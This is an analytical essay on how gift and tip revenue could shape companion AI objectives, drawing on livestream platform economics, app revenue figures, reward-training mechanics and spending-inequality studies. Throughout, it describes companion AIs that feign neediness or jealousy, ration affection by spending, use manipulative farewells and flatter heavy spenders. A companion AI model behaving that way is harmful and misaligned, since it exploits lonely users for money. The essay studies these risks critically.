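# How income from virtual gifts and tips would shape the objectives of companion AI

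## How gift payments work on livestreams and in companion apps

Virtual gifts are digital items that people buy with real money and send to a performer or character, most often during a livestream. A gift might be a dancing bear or a galaxy that fills the screen for a few seconds. The platform sells the gift, keeps a share of the price and pays the performer. Gifts are one kind of tip, which is any voluntary payment to a performer or character, including paid messages. TikTok, YouTube and Twitch run versions of this system, and some apps now sell gifts for characters that no human plays.

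Companion apps offer companion AI, meaning chatbots or avatars that companies present as a friend, partner or confidant for continuing emotional interaction. The prompt, the model's training and the app around it together set the companion's persona, which is the character it presents. Users can often choose its name, face and voice.

Livestream gifts and companion apps both draw on parasocial relationships, in which a person feels a bond with a performer or character who does not know them or cannot return the bond in kind. These bonds are less one-sided than a fan's attachment to a film star, since a streamer may read out a viewer's name and a chatbot answers every message. But a streamer with thousands of viewers knows few of them, and a chatbot cannot return a user's affection in kind.

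### From coins to the streamer's payout

To send a gift, people first buy an in-app currency, such as coins or gems. This makes the real price harder to see, because the gift menu lists prices in coins instead of money. YouTube's *Virtual items policy for viewers* gives the example of a viewer who has 500 Jewels, YouTube's currency, and picks a gift that costs 1,000. YouTube offers the cheapest bundle that covers the gap, which is 700 Jewels for $9.99. After sending the gift, the viewer has 200 Jewels left, which YouTube does not refund. Viewers may spend up to $2,000 a day and $8,000 a week on Jewels and YouTube's other paid reactions combined. These limits matter mainly to "whales", the industry's term for the few heavy spenders who supply a large share of revenue.

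The gift appears on top of the video once the viewer sends it, and YouTube may show the sender's username and photo to everyone watching. Gift animations on TikTok and YouTube last three to ten seconds, according to *Entertainment Redefined*, a report TikTok commissioned from the market research firm Ipsos.

Ipsos describes viewers who send a particular gift to make a request and streamers who respond with a shoutout or a tailored performance. Tubefilter's *On TikTok Live, viewers are buying enough virtual gifts to pay 60,000* (2025) describes two streamers who respond in different ways. One, a baker, dances along to the gift animations while she pipes cupcakes. Another asked for "galaxies", which cost about $15 each, in exchange for answering questions, which is closer to a sale than a present. When Ipsos asked TikTok users in June and July 2025 why they send gifts, 35% said to show appreciation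 for the creator's content and 34% said to stand out or be noticed among the viewers. Ipsos surveyed only people who already knew about livestream gifts, so the results are better evidence of why people give than of how many people do.

Gifts also count toward rankings. According to YouTube's *Live leaderboard for top fans*, viewers earn points for chat messages, paid messages and gifts. YouTube lists the 50 viewers with the most points and gives the top three a badge, though streamers can turn the list off. TikTok also ranks streamers in a Creator League, which it updates daily based on the gifts and other engagement each streamer receives.

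The last step is dividing the money, and the platforms' legal terms describe gifts differently from how most viewers probably think of them. TikTok's *Virtual Items Policy* (2025) states that a person who sends a gift transfers neither money nor anything else of value to another user. The viewer has bought a digital item from TikTok, which then credits the streamer with Diamonds, its measure of popularity, and pays the streamer based partly on them. TikTok's older European terms, the *Coins Policy* (2022), called gifts the "key factor" in judging how popular a piece of content is.

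How much reaches the streamer depends on the platform and on where the viewer bought the currency:

- **YouTube.** Under YouTube's *Virtual Items Program Policies for Creators*, every two Jewels earn the creator one cent. A 700-Jewel gift therefore pays $3.50. If the viewer bought those Jewels for $9.99, the creator's share is about 35%.
- **Twitch.** The streaming-software vendor Streamlabs lists 100 Bits, Twitch's currency, at $1.40 on a desktop computer, of which the streamer gets $1, or 71%. In the mobile app 95 Bits cost $1.99, which cuts the streamer's share to about 48%.
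- **TikTok.** Gifts cost from one cent to about $560, and TikTok keeps roughly half, by Tubefilter's account. Coins have also been cheaper outside the app stores: MacRumors' *TikTok May Be Breaking App Store Rules by Avoiding Commissions on Tips* (2024) describes an offer to save around 25% by buying on TikTok's website.

TikTok now ties a streamer's share of gift income to the streamer's behavior, so "half" is only an approximation. American streamers used to get a flat 50% of the value of their Diamonds, according to the creator newsletter Live Success. Under the newer scheme, a stream shorter than five minutes can earn as little as 20%, and one longer than 25 minutes earns 38% before bonuses. TikTok's *Scaled LIVE rewards* sets the maximum at 53% and lists what raises the share: longer streams, new followers, more days on air, an active fan club and a high place in the Creator League.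 A streamer who stays on air longer and recruits more followers can therefore earn much more than another who receives identical gifts.

### What companion apps charge for

A companion app has no streamer to pay, so the company keeps whatever is left after the app store's cut. Its main running cost is computing. MiniMax, the Chinese developer of the companion apps Talkie (sold abroad) and Xingye (sold in China), reported in its draft prospectus that the computing needed to answer users and customers made up 93% of its cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025. That figure covers all its products, not only the companion apps. A streamer performs once for the whole audience, while a companion app company pays for the computing behind each reply to each user. A user who chats for hours without paying therefore loses the company money, unless advertising covers the cost.

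Companies recover that cost in several ways, and often combine them in one app. The simplest is a subscription. Xingye's costs 12 yuan a month, about $1.70, according to Sixth Tone's *Cracking the Love Code*, which relies largely on 2024 figures. Subscribers get faster replies, automatic voice playback and a daily allowance of "star diamonds", the app's currency.

Other companies sell message credits or limit how much users can chat for free. *AI Chat Girlfriend*, an App Store app from the Turkish developer Feel Apps, does the latter. It is free to download, and a "Pro" subscription, which starts at $6.99 a week, unlocks unlimited chats, photos and voice calls. Feel Apps also sells coin packs for $0.99 to $19.99, but does not specify in its store listing what a coin buys.

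The same app sells the closest equivalent to a livestream gift. Its users move through six relationship levels, from Stranger to Soulmate, and the developer promotes gifts with the line "Send your girlfriend gifts, grow closer and watch her open up to you." This is paid intimacy, which means charging for signs of closeness such as affection levels, private messages or romantic content. No performer receives a share of the gift, and only the persona can respond to it, in ways the company controls.

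Xingye combines new outfits and random draws in a single product. Its users collect AI-generated cards that show their companion in different clothes, poses and settings. They get the cards through gacha, the gaming term for paid random draws of items that vary in rarity. Users earn some free draws by chatting enough with the companion, then pay 2 to 100 yuan per card. Sixth Tone reports that people have spent hundreds of yuan trying to get one particular image, and that users can resell their cards to one another. One 18-year-old spent 2,000 to 3,000 yuan on cards in four months. Over the same period, she spent more than 7,000 yuan on a customized ring and a gold bracelet, apparently outside the app, so a user's devotion does not always bring the developer revenue.

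Advertising completes the list, and for Talkie and Xingye it is the largest source of income. MiniMax breaks down the two apps' combined revenue as follows (percentages calculated from its figures):

| Source of revenue | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | none | $14.60m (75%) | $11.19m (60%) |
| Subscriptions | $0.59m (78%) | $3.96m (20%) | $6.60m (35%) |
| In-app top-ups | $0.16m (22%) | $0.90m (5%) | $0.96m (5%) |
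| Total | $0.76m | $19.46m | $18.75m |

People buy currency through top-ups and spend it on cards and other virtual items, so any income from gifts would fall within that 5%. This figure somewhat understates what people pay for cards, since subscriptions also include currency they can trade for cards. Even so, subscriptions more than doubled between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while top-ups grew by about a third.

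These accounts cover only one company, and apps with a more explicitly romantic pitch may earn their money differently. Still, subscriptions look like the standard way to charge users directly, and advertising can bring in more than either subscriptions or top-ups in an app with a large free audience. Coins and virtual items are common but bring in little income. Users can give gifts to the character in some apps, but there is little sign that any large companion app relies on them for its income. Talkie and Xingye's income now depends mostly on engagement, meaning measured use such as session length, number of messages and return visits, because advertisers pay when users view or click.

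### Earnings in 2025 and 2026

Companion apps have attracted many users but earned little from each. MiniMax's apps Talkie and Xingye averaged 20.1 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and 1.39 million people paid for something during that period. Subscriptions and top-ups brought in about $5.40 per paying user over the nine months. MiniMax's gross margin on all its consumer products was 4.7%, up from a negative margin in 2024. Those products include a video generator that earned nearly as much as the companion apps, so the margin on the companion apps alone could be higher or lower.

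Reporting on the rest of the Chinese market is similar. KrASIA's *Emotional companion apps stumble after early hype*, a translation of a mid-2025 article by the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that users of one top app paid a total of only $400,000 to $500,000 a month. The sources are anonymous, but the amount is plausible because MiniMax's accounts imply that users of Talkie and Xingye paid about $405,000 a month in 2024. Another product reportedly spent at least $10 million a quarter on marketing. Several well-funded Chinese AI companies had already closed their companion apps, and monthly downloads of Xingye on Apple devices fell from 4.86 million in January 2025 to 930,000 in May.

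The audience in China had stopped growing as well. Caixin Global's *China's AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) reports, citing the research firm QuestMobile, that Xingye and ByteDance's BagelBell each lost more than 12% of their monthly users in the year to June 2025. Chinese AI social apps together had 71.9 million monthly users in August 2025, compared with more than 650 million for AI search engines and assistants. MiniMax's combined user count rose over roughly the same period, which suggests that Talkie was growing abroad while Xingye shrank in China.

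One exception was HiWaifu, a smaller app with few staff and a modest marketing budget. It took in more than 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) in 2024 and reportedly made a profit within its first year. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. KrASIA's *MiniMax's ARR tops USD 150 million* reports that the company earned $53.1 million from consumer products in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. That total again includes the video tools.

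In 2026, regulation changed the Chinese market more abruptly than weak sales had. Fu (2026) reported in *'I still miss him'* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services to comply with new rules on emotional manipulation and dependence, which took effect on July 15. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which lets them build AI characters and stories. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Fu she doubted that the rules would substantially derail the development of companion services, because the companies were already working on alternatives.

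Low earnings give companies a reason to look for new ways to charge. MiniMax told investors that it planned to broaden its "monetization channels" and raise revenue per user. Gifts are an obvious candidate, since an animation and a grateful reply probably cost far less to produce than hours of conversation. It is less clear that users would buy many of them, since KrASIA reported that extra paid features had added little revenue at the top app it described.

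A shift toward gifts could still matter a good deal, because a companion's income can affect its objective. An objective here is what a system is in effect selected or trained to increase, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In an example unrelated to gifts, an employee of a companion developer in Silicon Valley told Sixth Tone that the company first aimed its product at men, but the model learned from user feedback, and women sent more of it. The characters drifted toward what women preferred, though by this account nobody at the company had decided to build a product for women. Men found the characters more reserved and tended to leave without comment, which reduced their influence further.

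Gifts are also feedback, and much of it would come from heavy spenders. If gifts became a main source of income, what would a companion be built to do?

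## How gift income could enter a companion system's objective

Gift income could shape a companion in five ways. Designers choose personas that sell, companies keep the version that earns more in a test, engineers train the model to give replies that increase spending, creators copy characters that earn money, and apps that earn too little close. Only training on spending makes income part of the training signal. In the other four cases, the model may never receive any data about payments, but the selection still favors companions that bring in more money.

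No published study appears to have trained a companion model on gift income, so the evidence for each route comes from related systems, such as chatbots tuned for engagement and software that ranks livestreams.

### Five routes from gifts to behavior

Designers have the most direct influence on a companion's objective. A company can release several personas, compare what users spend on each, and model the next ones on the best seller. It can also program the app to respond to payments, without any training. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, reports that Replika's avatar stands behind the subscription screen and expresses positive sentiments when the user buys something for it.

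Companies also choose between versions of a product with A/B tests, in which they assign users at random to one of two versions and compare the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test ran for seven days, and the new and old models typically got 10% of traffic each. Seven of the eight models Meta released after the public launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users interacted with them.

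Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot named Ash, tests the chatbot's instructions in a similar way. *SAGE* (2026) describes the process. Software analyzes recent conversations and proposes new instructions, and the company tries up to three clinically reviewed candidates at a time on real users. The main measure is whether people return the next day, which the app logs automatically. Slingshot AI excludes candidates that do worse on checks for safety or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Neither company uses money as its main measure, but a companion app could run the same process with revenue per user instead, and the test would then favor instructions that lead users to buy more gifts.

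Engineers could also train the companion's replies directly on spending. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, called a reward, for its output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. The closest system in use ranks livestreams on Kwai, an app from the Chinese company Kuaishou. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes its training, which gave a reward of 1 when a viewer sent a gift and 0 otherwise, along with similar rewards for actions such as following a streamer. In a test from July to October 2024, revenue rose by 38.64%, while the number of weekly gift-givers rose by only 5.37%. If the revenue came mostly from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more, even though the reward did not depend on the size of the gift.

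Kwai's system chooses which streams people see but doesn't write anything, so it is only an analogy for a companion. The test also shows how noisy gift revenue is. Even with more than 20 million users receiving the new ranking, the 95% confidence interval for the revenue gain ran from 13% to 60%. The developer of a companion app with far fewer users would struggle to tell from a week of gifts which of two personas earns more. They might choose one that earned more by chance, or go back to measuring engagement.

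Gifts are also rare, so engineers have a reason to use a proxy, a more common signal that tends to accompany spending. In Kwai's data, about 0.01% of the training examples included a gift, compared with 3% for clicks. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that Kuaishou engineers used clicks to guide another livestream recommender for this reason.

Many companion companies also use a proxy called a reward model, which predicts a score such as user approval and helps developers choose or train replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes one built from user interactions for the companion app Chai and reports that retention rose by more than 30%. Meta's team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a reply a thumbs-up. The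 team found these models too easy to exploit for direct reinforcement learning, so it used them only to help select training examples.

*MMBee* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Kuaishou system that uses images, speech and comments from each 30-second segment of a livestream to predict whether a particular viewer will send a gift. A companion company could train a similar model on its chat logs and use it to score possible replies.

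On some platforms, users create the characters. If creators received a share of the gifts, they could see which characters earned the most and copy them. A written character description is probably easier to copy than a streamer's talent. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Exploring the Head Effect in Live Streaming Platforms*, model how human streamers respond to income. Their formula, in words, is:

change in quality = speed of adjustment × ((1 − platform's commission) × revenue per viewer × viewers gained per unit of quality − cost per unit of quality)

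A streamer keeps improving the content as long as the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost. The same logic would apply to neediness, which costs the creator of an AI character almost nothing to add. But Zhang and Dong treat revenue per viewer as a fixed average, which leaves out the possibility that a character loses viewers but earns more in gifts from the few who remain.

Selection can also happen between companies. If apps with needy characters earn more, other apps run out of money first, and needy characters become the norm even if most designers would have preferred something else. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), citing the data firm Appfigures, reports that the top 10% of companion apps take 89% of the category's revenue, leaving little for the rest. That figure does not show why apps close, and low income is not the only possible cause. The Chinese shutdowns of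 2026, for example, followed new regulation.

### Why a few users count for so much

Gifts and subscriptions give different weight to each user. With a subscription, every user who stays counts the same:

subscription income = price × number of users who stay

With gifts, each user counts in proportion to what they spend:

gift income = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

Here g₁ and g₂ are the amounts that users 1 and 2 spend, and n is the number of users. A user who spends $200 counts as much as 40 users who spend $5 each.

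An invented example shows how this could change which persona a company prefers. Suppose the company tries two personas on 120 users each for a month. Persona A is candid, and 100 of its users stay. Of these, 90 light spenders spend $5 each on gifts, and ten heavy spenders spend $100 each. Persona B is needy and often tells users how lonely it is without them. Only 80 of its users stay, but while 70 light spenders still spend $5 each, the ten heavy spenders spend $200 each.

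| How users pay | Candid persona A | Needy persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts with no limit | $1,450 | $2,350 |
| Gifts capped at $100 per user | $1,450 | $1,350 |
| $10 subscription | $1,000 (100 users) | $800 (80 users) |
| $10 subscription, and B pleads with users who try to cancel | $1,000 (100 users) | $1,100 (110 users) |

B would earn more than A from gifts but less from subscriptions. Losing 20 light payers costs B only $100 in gifts, so B would still earn more than A if its heavy spenders gave just over $110 each. Only a low cap on spending could reverse this result. With a cap of $150 per user, B would still earn $1,850 to A's $1,450, and YouTube's limit of $2,000 a day would make no difference.

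Subscriptions don't guarantee protection either, because B earns more under both systems if its pleading persuades enough people to stay. All of this assumes that neediness doubles what heavy spenders give, which nobody appears to have measured.

### Training directly on gifts

A company that used gifts as the training reward would carry the same imbalance into the model. Suppose the model gives reply y in conversation x, and the user then sends a gift of g dollars. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the update to the model is:

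update = average of g × ∇ log π(y | x)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y in conversation x. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that reply more likely, and g determines how far to move. In many reinforcement learning methods, the size of the update is proportional to the reward, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains. One $500 gift therefore affects training as much as 500 gifts of $1. A reply that brings no gift has no direct effect unless engineers first subtract the average gift from every reward. If they do, training makes that reply less likely.

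Engineers often limit rewards to keep training stable, which can weaken the influence of large gifts. Clipping restricts every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, so a $500 gift and a $1 gift both count as 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that a system trained this way learns to increase how often rewards come instead of their sum. If every paying user in the example sent a single gift, A would score 100 and B would score 80, so clipping would favor A, the candid persona. But clipping limits each gift, not each person's total, so a heavy spender who sent 200 gifts of $1 would still count 200 times.

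Normalizing has a more mixed effect. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes a common version, which subtracts the average of a batch of training examples from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. Engineers usually normalize the advantage, meaning how much better an output did than expected, but gift amounts can illustrate the effect. In a batch of 1,000 replies where 100 bring $1 and the rest bring nothing, each $1 gift counts as 3 after normalizing. If one of the other replies brings $500, that gift counts as about 32, only about ten times as much as a $1 gift in the original batch. However, the $500 gift also reduces the value of each $1 gift in its own batch to less than 0.03.

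Developers also commonly penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. The model can then earn an extremely high reward without becoming any more useful. The reward models they measured did not have this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes a similar observation about widely used open-source reward models, and its experiments add extreme values artificially.

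Wang, Liu and Miao (2019) report in *A Deep Probabilistic Model for Customer Lifetime Value Prediction* that the total each customer spends can be heavy-tailed. They also warn that a common way of training prediction models is sensitive to the top spenders. A reward measured in raw dollars would probably be riskier than the reward models that developers use now.

### Traits that gift income would favor

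If gifts became a main source of income, companion systems would probably develop traits that give users, especially heavy spenders, a reason to pay again. Visible delight at payment is the easiest to predict. People send gifts partly for the reaction, so a flat response makes a second gift less likely. Designers can script the delight, as in Replika, or training can produce it if warm thanks tend to lead to more gifts.

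A companion's delight at a gift is worth less to the user if the companion is equally warm all the time, so gift income also favors rationing affection according to spending, as with the relationship levels in Feel Apps' *AI Chat Girlfriend*. A model might learn to do something similar in training. *Learning to Sell* (2026) describes a language model trained to sell products, with a reward based partly on how much surplus it extracted from buyers. The share of items it sold fell during the first 20 training steps, as the model began to reject low offers, and recovered once it learned to make effective counteroffers. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, had the highest sales rate of the comparison models but earned a lower reward than the trained seller because it accepted some poor offers. A companion that withheld affection until the user paid more would be using the same strategy, although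 haggling over products is very different from a relationship.

Users have more reason to send a gift when a character seems to need something than when it seems content. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that a companion's simulated distress draws on people's motivation to care for others as well as their own attachment, which makes the companion harder to leave.

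A companion's jealousy would discourage users from spending time and money elsewhere, and would start quarrels that a gift could settle. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found need and jealousy in interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. One woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. The quarrels brought in money, though from messages rather than gifts, and nobody outside the company knows whether it planned them.

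A companion system whose objective includes gift income should also discourage users from leaving, because people who leave send no more gifts. This behavior is weak evidence of gift income, though, because any business that earns from attention has the same incentive. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2025) found that manipulative farewells raised engagement after the user said goodbye by up to 14 times, with no gifts involved.

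Agreement with every user is also ambiguous evidence that gift income has shaped a companion's objective. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that sycophancy can arise even when agreement earns no reward. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable has a reason to shift some answers toward what users already believe. If gifts shaped the objective, the companion should agree more with people who spend more. An auditor could test for this, and for affection rationed by spending, by sending the same messages from accounts with different spending histories.

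### Reasons the prediction could fail

A needy persona might exhaust the users who spend the most. Suppose B's ten heavy spenders quit after the first month and everyone else spends as before. By the end of the second month, B has earned $2,700 and A has earned $2,900. Damage to the company's reputation could also reduce income by putting off new users.

Some companies plan for this kind of trade-off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) reports that user satisfaction suffered when Pinterest's engineers tested an ad-ranking system trained on revenue alone. Their main version also includes an estimate of the ad's value to the user. But concern for long-term income gives a company a reason only to keep heavy spenders from leaving, not to keep them from spending too much. A persona that kept ten people spending $200 a month for years would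 do very well if judged by long-term income.

Refunds also reduce the advantage of manipulation. In the example, B's heavy spenders would have to reclaim $900 of their $2,000, or 45%, to bring B's income down to A's. The refunds must arrive in time to affect the decision. If a company picks the winner after a seven-day test and most refunds come in the third week, it will already have chosen the needy persona.

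The best argument for gifts is that people who can afford to pay would cover the costs of those who cannot. Every reply costs money to compute, and a subscription excludes anyone who cannot spare $10. Gifts also do not require a needy persona, since the candid persona A earns more from gifts ($1,450) than from subscriptions ($1,000). A company could protect this kind of giving by keeping payment data away from the persona, so that the companion treats everyone alike. It would also have to exclude gift revenue from its A/B tests, or they would still favor whichever persona brought in more money.

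Gifts might also add little to the incentives that companies already have. Advertising already gives apps such as Talkie and Xingye a reason to keep people chatting. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice between ads and subscriptions for AI systems that answer questions. A reply with an ad earns money as soon as the user engages with it, while a reply without one pays off only by keeping the user and making a later subscription more likely. Ads and subscriptions both reward keeping users coming back, so both could favor companions that act needy or jealous and make it hard to say goodbye. Gifts differ in that a heavy spender's gifts have no natural limit, whereas a subscriber pays a fixed price and ad income is limited by the time a person can spend on the app.

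Some evidence suggests that users do not want endless flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make economic decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were somewhat less willing to use it again. The study also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward greater sycophancy. However, it examined advice, not companionship, and its averages count each participant's preferences equally, much as a subscription does. If a few people liked flattery enough to spend heavily on it, gifts could reward flattery that most users did not want.

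### How an AI companion differs from a human streamer

Much of what researchers know about gifts comes from human streamers, who perform for an audience. Most companions chat in private, which probably makes gifts less attractive. Standing out among the viewers was a common reason for giving in the Ipsos survey, and a private chat has no other viewers to outbid and no leaderboard, unless the company adds them. But privacy also makes manipulation harder to notice. If a streamer told ten viewers that each was her favorite, they would probably find out, whereas a companion could tell a million people the same thing in private.

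Streamers get tired, but a companion is available at any hour, and users need not worry about annoying it, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes. This availability strengthens the prediction because a companion can ask every user for reassurance every night. It also weakens the prediction, since a streamer's shoutout is valuable partly because her attention is scarce, and a chatbot's attention is not. A company that wants to charge for closeness therefore has to create scarcity, for example with message limits or relationship levels.

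Tailoring personas to users probably strengthens the prediction the most. A streamer gives one performance to everyone, so begging for gifts risks driving away the light payers. A companion app could show each group a different persona. If the 90 light payers in the example got candid persona A and the ten heavy spenders got needy persona B, the company would earn $2,450, more than with either persona alone.

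Game companies already try to identify heavy spenders. Chen, Guitart and colleagues (2018), in *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models*, argue that spotting them early lets developers act within the game to retain them. *Out of the Box Thinking* (2023) describes a system that sorts players into high and low spenders to help predict how much each will be worth. A companion app could use similar predictions to decide how its character behaves, and it would also have the user's private conversations to draw on.

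The last major difference is that a company owns the persona. A streamer may feel ashamed of pressing a lonely viewer for money, and can refuse to do it or move to another platform. An AI character has no such independence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) argues that corporate control, including subscriptions, model changes and memory limits, can turn teenagers' emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. Someone who stops paying might lose access to a character they have known for years.

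People could also give less to an AI character than to a streamer, because the money goes to the company that runs the character instead of helping someone earn a living. Company ownership also makes regulation easier, because a regulator that objected to begging could order one company to stop it in every chat instead of pursuing thousands of individual streamers.

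## Who pays: spending records from livestreams and games

On livestreams, a few percent of gift buyers can supply most of the money. Mobile games vary more. In some, 1% of paying players account for over a third of revenue, while in others all paying players spend about the same amount. No companion company appears to have published a similar breakdown, so these records are the best available guide to how strongly heavy spenders would influence a companion AI selected for gift income.

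### How unevenly viewers pay

The most extreme figures come from Douyu, a Chinese livestreaming site best known for video games. In a sample of 100 popular channels over two weeks in December 2016, about 2.7% of gift buyers bought 80.2% of gifts by value. Gifts cost between 0.1 and 500 yuan (about 1 cent to $72), and most buyers chose only cheap ones. The two weeks included Christmas, so a viewer who bought one expensive gift for the holiday would look the same in the data as one who bought expensive gifts all year.

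*Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (Zhao, Diep and colleagues, 2025) examines the public chat from more than a million hours of YouTube streams by 1,923 virtual YouTubers between early 2017 and July 2023. Virtual YouTubers, or VTubers, perform behind animated avatars. Their viewers can send Superchats, which are paid messages that stay highlighted in the chat and cost roughly $1 to $500. Of the 6.75 million people who wrote in these chats, 7.96% sent at least one Superchat and 12.65% bought a monthly channel membership, while more than 80% spent nothing.

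VTubers resemble companion characters in that an agency often owns the avatar, the channel and the content, and can replace the person behind them. But a human still reads the messages and decides how to respond.

Zhao and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone pays the same amount and approaches 1 when one person pays nearly everything. To calculate it, rank n payers from the lowest spender to the highest, and let xᵢ be the amount that payer number i spent:

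Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σ xᵢ)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all payers. Suppose four viewers pay $1 each and a fifth pays $16. The top of the fraction is −4 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 64 = 60 and the bottom is 5 × 20 = 100, so the Gini is 0.6.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a Gini for each VTuber's Superchat senders. For most VTubers it was around 0.6 or higher, and it leveled off at 0.8 to 0.9 for those with the most payers. In the invented example of companion personas, the Gini is 0.59 among the candid persona's payers and 0.73 among the needy persona's. Real audiences are often at least as uneven as these invented ones.

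These Ginis leave out everyone who paid nothing. For the median VTuber, 5% of chatters sent a Superchat. If those 5% have a Gini of 0.6, the Gini for all chatters is 1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.98. Two studies of the same platform could therefore report very different figures just because one counted only payers.

Much of the difference in spending between viewers comes from how often they pay. Most Superchats cost between $1 and $10. Loyal viewers, meaning those who chatted in at least half of a VTuber's streams for two months in a row, paid about as much per Superchat as other viewers but sent far more of them. Limiting the price of a single gift would therefore do little to reduce loyal viewers' influence.

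### How heavy spenders respond to a change in the platform

A third set of livestream records covers a rule change on a major Asian gaming platform. In *Do Non-monetary Virtual Gifts Enhance or Diminish Voluntary Paid Gifts?*, Ghose, Mayya and Yu (2023) analyzed individual gift records from May to December 2019. The appendix to a later version, by Yu, Mayya and Ghose, gives an average payment of 1,042.5, a standard deviation of 3,563.4 and a maximum of 311,840, about 300 times the average.

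The appendix gives these amounts in a local currency without naming it, so they cannot be converted to dollars. Each is the amount one viewer paid one streamer in a week, excluding weeks with no payment. A viewer who supported five streamers counts as five cases, and the averages do not show what share of the money came from the top 1% of viewers.

In November 2019, the platform began giving viewers more coins for time spent watching, which they could exchange for free stickers to send to streamers. Paid gifts also increased. Yu and colleagues estimate that weekly payments per streamer rose by about 4,283 units among the top quarter of spenders and 189 units among the rest, so heavy spenders accounted for most of the gain. If a companion company tested a new feature by its effect on gift revenue, it could get a similar result and would mainly learn what heavy spenders liked.

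### What public gift records miss

Researchers who record gifts on public streams see only part of what people spend. The clearest example is ADM+S Centre's *Research reveals the real cost of TikTok superstar economy* (2024). Patrik Wikström, a professor at the Australian research center, worked with ABC News to monitor gifts to 84 top streamers in Australia and New Zealand from November 18 to December 18, 2023. Viewers gave $1.9 million in total, presumably in Australian dollars. The top spender gave $50,000 and the sixth-highest gave $27,000, so the top six gave at least $185,000, or about 10% of the total.

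The viewer in sixth place then shared his full TikTok purchase history. He had spent more than $300,000 that month, including $30,000 in one night. The monitoring had recorded less than a tenth of this. He may have sent the rest to streamers outside the sample. If so, a study of one streamer's audience would miss most of what its heaviest spenders pay across the platform.

Viewers sent up to 80% of the gifts during "battles", in which two streamers compete to see whose fans spend the most in five minutes. Their spending therefore depended on the contest as well as on their feelings for a streamer. In one transaction the investigators observed, TikTok kept 60% of the price, more than the roughly 50% that Tubefilter reports.

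The public records that Zhao and colleagues used also left out private and deleted streams, as well as people who watched without writing in the chat. The records did not show what each member paid, because public chat data do not include membership tiers. Silent viewers seem less likely to pay, so the true share of viewers who sent a Superchat is probably well below 7.96%.

Surveys can produce a much higher figure. In the survey that TikTok commissioned from Ipsos, 68% of TikTok users said they had tried sending gifts, according to Tubefilter. But Ipsos surveyed only 300 users aged 18 to 49, all of whom already knew about livestream gifts, and the 68% would include anyone who had sent a single one-cent gift. The survey also does not show how much each person spent.

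### Mobile games show several patterns

The largest study of game spending, *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), suggests that a small group of heavy spenders is common but not inevitable. It analyzed $4.7 billion in purchases by 69.1 million players of 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. It used transaction records, whereas the studies of Douyu, VTubers and TikTok used publicly visible gifts. The study sorted the games into four groups, three of them named after the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of customers supply 80% of revenue.

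*Cracking the Code*, a white paper about the study, describes how payments are divided in each group, and Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization* gives the average spending of the top 1%:

- **Uniform.** Paying players spend roughly equal amounts. The top 1% spend an average of $19 each.
- **Sub-Pareto.** The top 20% typically supply 62% of revenue, and the top 1% average $138.
- **Quasi-Pareto.** Players at every level contribute, but the heavier spenders contribute much more. The top 1% average $660.
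- **Hyper-Pareto.** The top 1% supply about 38% of revenue and average about $1,700.

*Cracking the Code* (2023) reports that the average spender in a hyper-Pareto game spent $8.26. This figure must be something like a median, because the top 1% spent an average of $1,711 each, which alone would raise the mean above $17. In the most extreme game, the top 1% spent an average of $66,285 each over the 624 days, and the highest-spending player in the dataset spent more than $2 million.

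Simulated casino games relied most on their top spenders, but the hyper-Pareto group included games of every genre and age rating. The study does not explain why only some games depend on a few players. A companion AI company that sold virtual gifts might therefore end up with any of the four spending patterns.

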